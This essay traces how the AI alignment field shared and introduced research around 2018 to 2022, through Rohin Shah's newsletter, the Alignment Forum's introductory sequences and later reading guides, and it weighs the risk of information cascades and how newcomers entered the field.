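Some readers depended more heavily on the newsletter. One wrote that if it disappeared, "I don't know how I would find all the new relevant papers and posts". In the EA Forum discussion, another called it a prominent clearinghouse for academic alignment research and guessed that a sizeable share of subscribers used it as their main source of such news. Anyone who relied on it this way would have missed the agent foundations work that Shah left out.

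These readers chose to comment, and few others did. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, Shah heard from someone about the newsletter's content only once every three or four weeks. He thought this was most likely because he told people things they had not known but agreed with once they read them. If so, he worried that they were not learning much. The lack of feedback also made his errors hard to find. He knew of very few mistakes in the newsletter's first year, and thought this was because he got so little feedback, not because he had made so few.

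He had expected the newsletter to be useful mainly for telling researchers about subfields other than their own. He thought it might also help newcomers learn without a mentor and improve the reputation of AI safety among other AI researchers. He was fairly confident only about the effect on reputation. People in the field thanked him often enough to persuade him that the newsletter was worth his time, but in 2021 he was as uncertain about its impact as he had been in 2019.

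### Could the newsletter mislead the whole field?

The only potential harm that Shah considered important was an information cascade. Applied to his newsletter, the worry works like this:

1. Nearly everyone in a small field reads the same issue, and many accept a claim in it without checking.
2. They mention the claim to one another.
3. Each of them notices that the others agree and becomes more confident, although they all got the claim from the same paragraph.

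Suppose Shah says a new training method works, and he is right about such things 70% of the time. A researcher with no other information should then be 70% confident that it works. If three equally reliable colleagues had also studied the method independently and reached the same conclusion, she could be about 97% confident. But if they had only read Shah's paragraph, she should stay at 70%, because their agreement adds no information.

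Shah was not too worried, because he doubted that any single idea would spread widely. Each issue contained so much that some readers would inevitably forget it. This is reasonable for someone who reads the email once. However, he also encouraged readers to search his spreadsheet whenever they came across an interesting paper, and to read his summary and opinion before deciding whether to read it. A reader who did this would see a forgotten opinion again just when it could have the most effect. Omissions could also affect readers regardless of what they remembered, since researchers who relied on Shah might never hear of a paper he left out.

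That left the big ideas he repeated often, such as his disagreement with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's view of AI safety. He said their view still seemed quite prevalent among researchers. So the newsletter had not converted everyone in its first year, but it may have changed narrower beliefs, such as whether one technique is more promising than another.

Shah also said he would be very surprised if researchers accepted a big idea only because other researchers believed it, though they might give those beliefs too much weight. This is most convincing for a researcher's own subject, but Shah's main aim was to tell researchers about other people's subjects, where they were less able to spot a mistake. A reader argued that cascades were unlikely because the newsletter clearly separated Shah's opinions from the claims of a paper's authors. Shah replied that journalists also label opinion and people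 still agree with them uncritically. He added that, with the newsletter, he was most worried about researchers who worked in different areas.

The same reader argued that people in this field were unusually alert to cascades. Shah considered this the main reason not to worry much, but he was not confident that it was enough. The reader also suggested having two contributors write separate opinions of the same paper, to show readers that they needed to judge it for themselves. This would have been a better safeguard than readers' alertness, but it would have taken more work.

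Neither Shah nor the readers who discussed the problem gave an example of a false belief that spread this way. Nobody seems to have searched for one systematically by tracing mistaken claims from the newsletter into later papers and discussions.

### The Forum's three introductions

Habryka wrote that a core goal in designing the Forum had been to make it easier for new people to start doing alignment research. He hoped its three introductory series would become a major part of how people entered the field. The series began in October 2018 and together produced about one post a day. The outlets also sent readers to one another. Shah compiled one of the series, and *alignment newsletter 31* included the Forum's launch among its highlights.

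Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*, about agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), the paper version, divides the subject into four problems:

- **Decision theory** asks how such an agent can choose well.
- **Embedded world-models** are the agent's picture of a world much larger than itself, which it has to build from the inside.
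- **Robust delegation** is a special case of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act faithfully on another's behalf. It arises, for example, when people hand a task to a machine more intelligent than they are.
- **Subsystem alignment** means keeping parts of an agent from working against the whole, including smaller agents that it creates by accident.

A newcomer would have come away with a list of open theoretical questions and no method for building a safe machine.

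Shah's series *Value Learning* began by asking whether a machine could work out exactly what people value from their behaviour and then safely pursue it. This is a natural first idea, and the series taught newcomers why it might fail. The first part mostly collected blog posts that others had already published, including one arguing that an observer can assign any values to a human. Shah concluded that the obvious version of the idea faced serious and perhaps insurmountable obstacles. He encouraged readers to try to disprove the arguments, because success might open up a new line of research. The second part questioned whether a machine needed a precise mathematical goal at all.

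Readers of *Value Learning* needed only the basic principles of machine learning, and Shah said they did not need to know about deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. In the first part, he left out researchers who inferred goals from behaviour for other purposes, but noted that their work might still be relevant to long-term safety.

In *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano (2018) covered his own proposal, starting with the problem and the intuitions behind his approach, then explaining the scheme and listing what remained to be done. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* was one of the first posts in the series, so readers met his narrow definition before his solution. It also got by far the most discussion, with 73 comments in the Forum's index, about half the total for the series. Several of the posts explaining the scheme have none, although the index may leave out some comments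 that non-members made on LessWrong.

Of the three approaches, Christiano's dealt most directly with modern machine learning systems. In the preface he called it the most concrete existing framework for aligning them, but said it was preliminary and not a silver bullet.

Together, the three series presented alignment as a young subject whose deep unsolved problems people could study largely by thinking and writing. That description fit much of the work on the Forum, but robustness and interpretability had no series of their own. A student who already knew how to test image classifiers could have read a good deal before learning that those skills were useful.

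### What the guides recommended later

Larks's reading advice in 2019 was shorter and put the argument that AI is a risk before the choice of an approach. For people who did not yet see AI as a major danger, he recommended an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper on the news site Vox. He sent people who were already convinced to Steinhardt's overview.

The Forum's 2021 guide for newcomers, part of *Welcome & FAQ!*, still listed the three original series first. It added a fourth, Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, which sets out the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. Larks also recommended Ngo's series as a more technical alternative to Piper's article. Readers who finished all four could write up their thoughts on LessWrong, the usual route for outsiders.

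Someone who became interested in alignment in late 2021 later described following this guide literally, as it was the first clear advice they had found. *Embedded Agency* was at the top of the list, so its illustrated version was the first alignment research they tried to read. They found it a confusing introduction but later came to appreciate it. At first they did not know of anything important beyond the four series, and they suggested that the Forum add courses such as AGI Safety Fundamentals, which had a much longer reading list.

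Another reader later complained that the guide was even more out of date, with nothing on interpretability and only an old part of Christiano's research. The people who replied for the site agreed that it needed updating. One had been meaning to do it for a while, and another offered to use a replacement paragraph, lightly edited, if somebody sent one in. Interpretability was therefore probably left out through neglect rather than because anyone had decided it did not count. But newcomers could not tell this from the guide, and the Forum's 2018 choices continued to influence what people read first.

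Another newcomer found Christiano's series through the guide. They enjoyed the first few posts, then noticed that many were from 2018 and that he had since written about a different method, imitative generalization. In a comment on the preface, they asked whether he had abandoned iterated amplification. Christiano replied that amplification was still plausible, but that there were limits on how capable it could make a system. He saw the newer method as a continuation that relied on very similar assumptions, and was now studying the hardest cases for methods of this kind.

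He also objected to the word "paradigm", which the Forum's guide had used for all four series. He had invented amplification, and he considered it one training strategy within a wider approach to research.

### How people entered the field

These accounts show that some newcomers used the Forum's guide, but not how many. People also used the outlets' material in other settings. In May 2019, for example, Shah answered questions about value learning at the AI Safety Reading Group, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019). A reader of Larks's first review, *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, thought it would be useful to donors and to anyone who wanted an overview of papers from MIRI and FHI.

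Other people entered through personal contact. Larks reported in 2019 that MIRI's workshops for computer scientists had led to hires at MIRI and elsewhere. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* describes a more personal approach, in which the writer helped people he met find ways to contribute. If someone read the Forum, attended a workshop and then got a job, it would be difficult to say whether the Forum or the workshop had mattered more.

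A survey could help if it asked researchers what they had read first and what had persuaded them to change careers, but the available surveys mostly addressed other questions. *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field-Building Insights* used data from AI Impacts and found that AI researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. It also looked at what was stopping people from becoming safety researchers. A sympathetic early-career researcher might have read Shah's newsletter, but could equally have heard the arguments from a supervisor or a friend.

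Another weakness of interviewing established safety researchers is that it leaves out people who tried to enter the field and gave up. The person who described starting with *Embedded Agency* persevered, but a newcomer who found it so confusing that they lost interest would probably never appear in such a study.

### Researchers with their own outlets

Not everyone working on safe AI depended on these outlets, though the accounts of readers who did could give that impression. Academic machine-learning researchers had their own conferences, workshops and labels. Someone studying fairness, robustness or interpretability could build a career under that name, hear about new work from colleagues, and never need to read the Forum. The separation was not complete, as the six researchers in Shah's sample show, but even if all of his 2,443 subscribers in 2021 had been academics, they would have been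 a small part of the machine-learning profession.

In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from AI. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* reports that 75% of them said at some point that they thought humanity would achieve advanced AI. Gates also asked whether they had heard of AI safety or AI alignment, which suggests that not all researchers knew the terms. Gates's work also suggested that machine-learning researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical material by people in their own field. *Embedded Agency*, though technical in places, was not written for machine-learning researchers.

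Some of these researchers probably met the subject in a different form. *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher's memoir of 12 years of arguments about AI risk, says "AI Safety" entered the mainstream AI community as a "sanitized, 'x-risk-free' version". Researchers could then work on making systems more reliable without discussing whether AI might kill everyone.

This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with an account Shah had heard of a reviewer who recommended rejecting a sound paper because its motivation was AGI safety. An author who removed that motivation to satisfy such a reviewer could reach a much larger audience. Shah's newsletter might then include the paper as alignment research, while most academics who read the paper would know it only as work on robustness.
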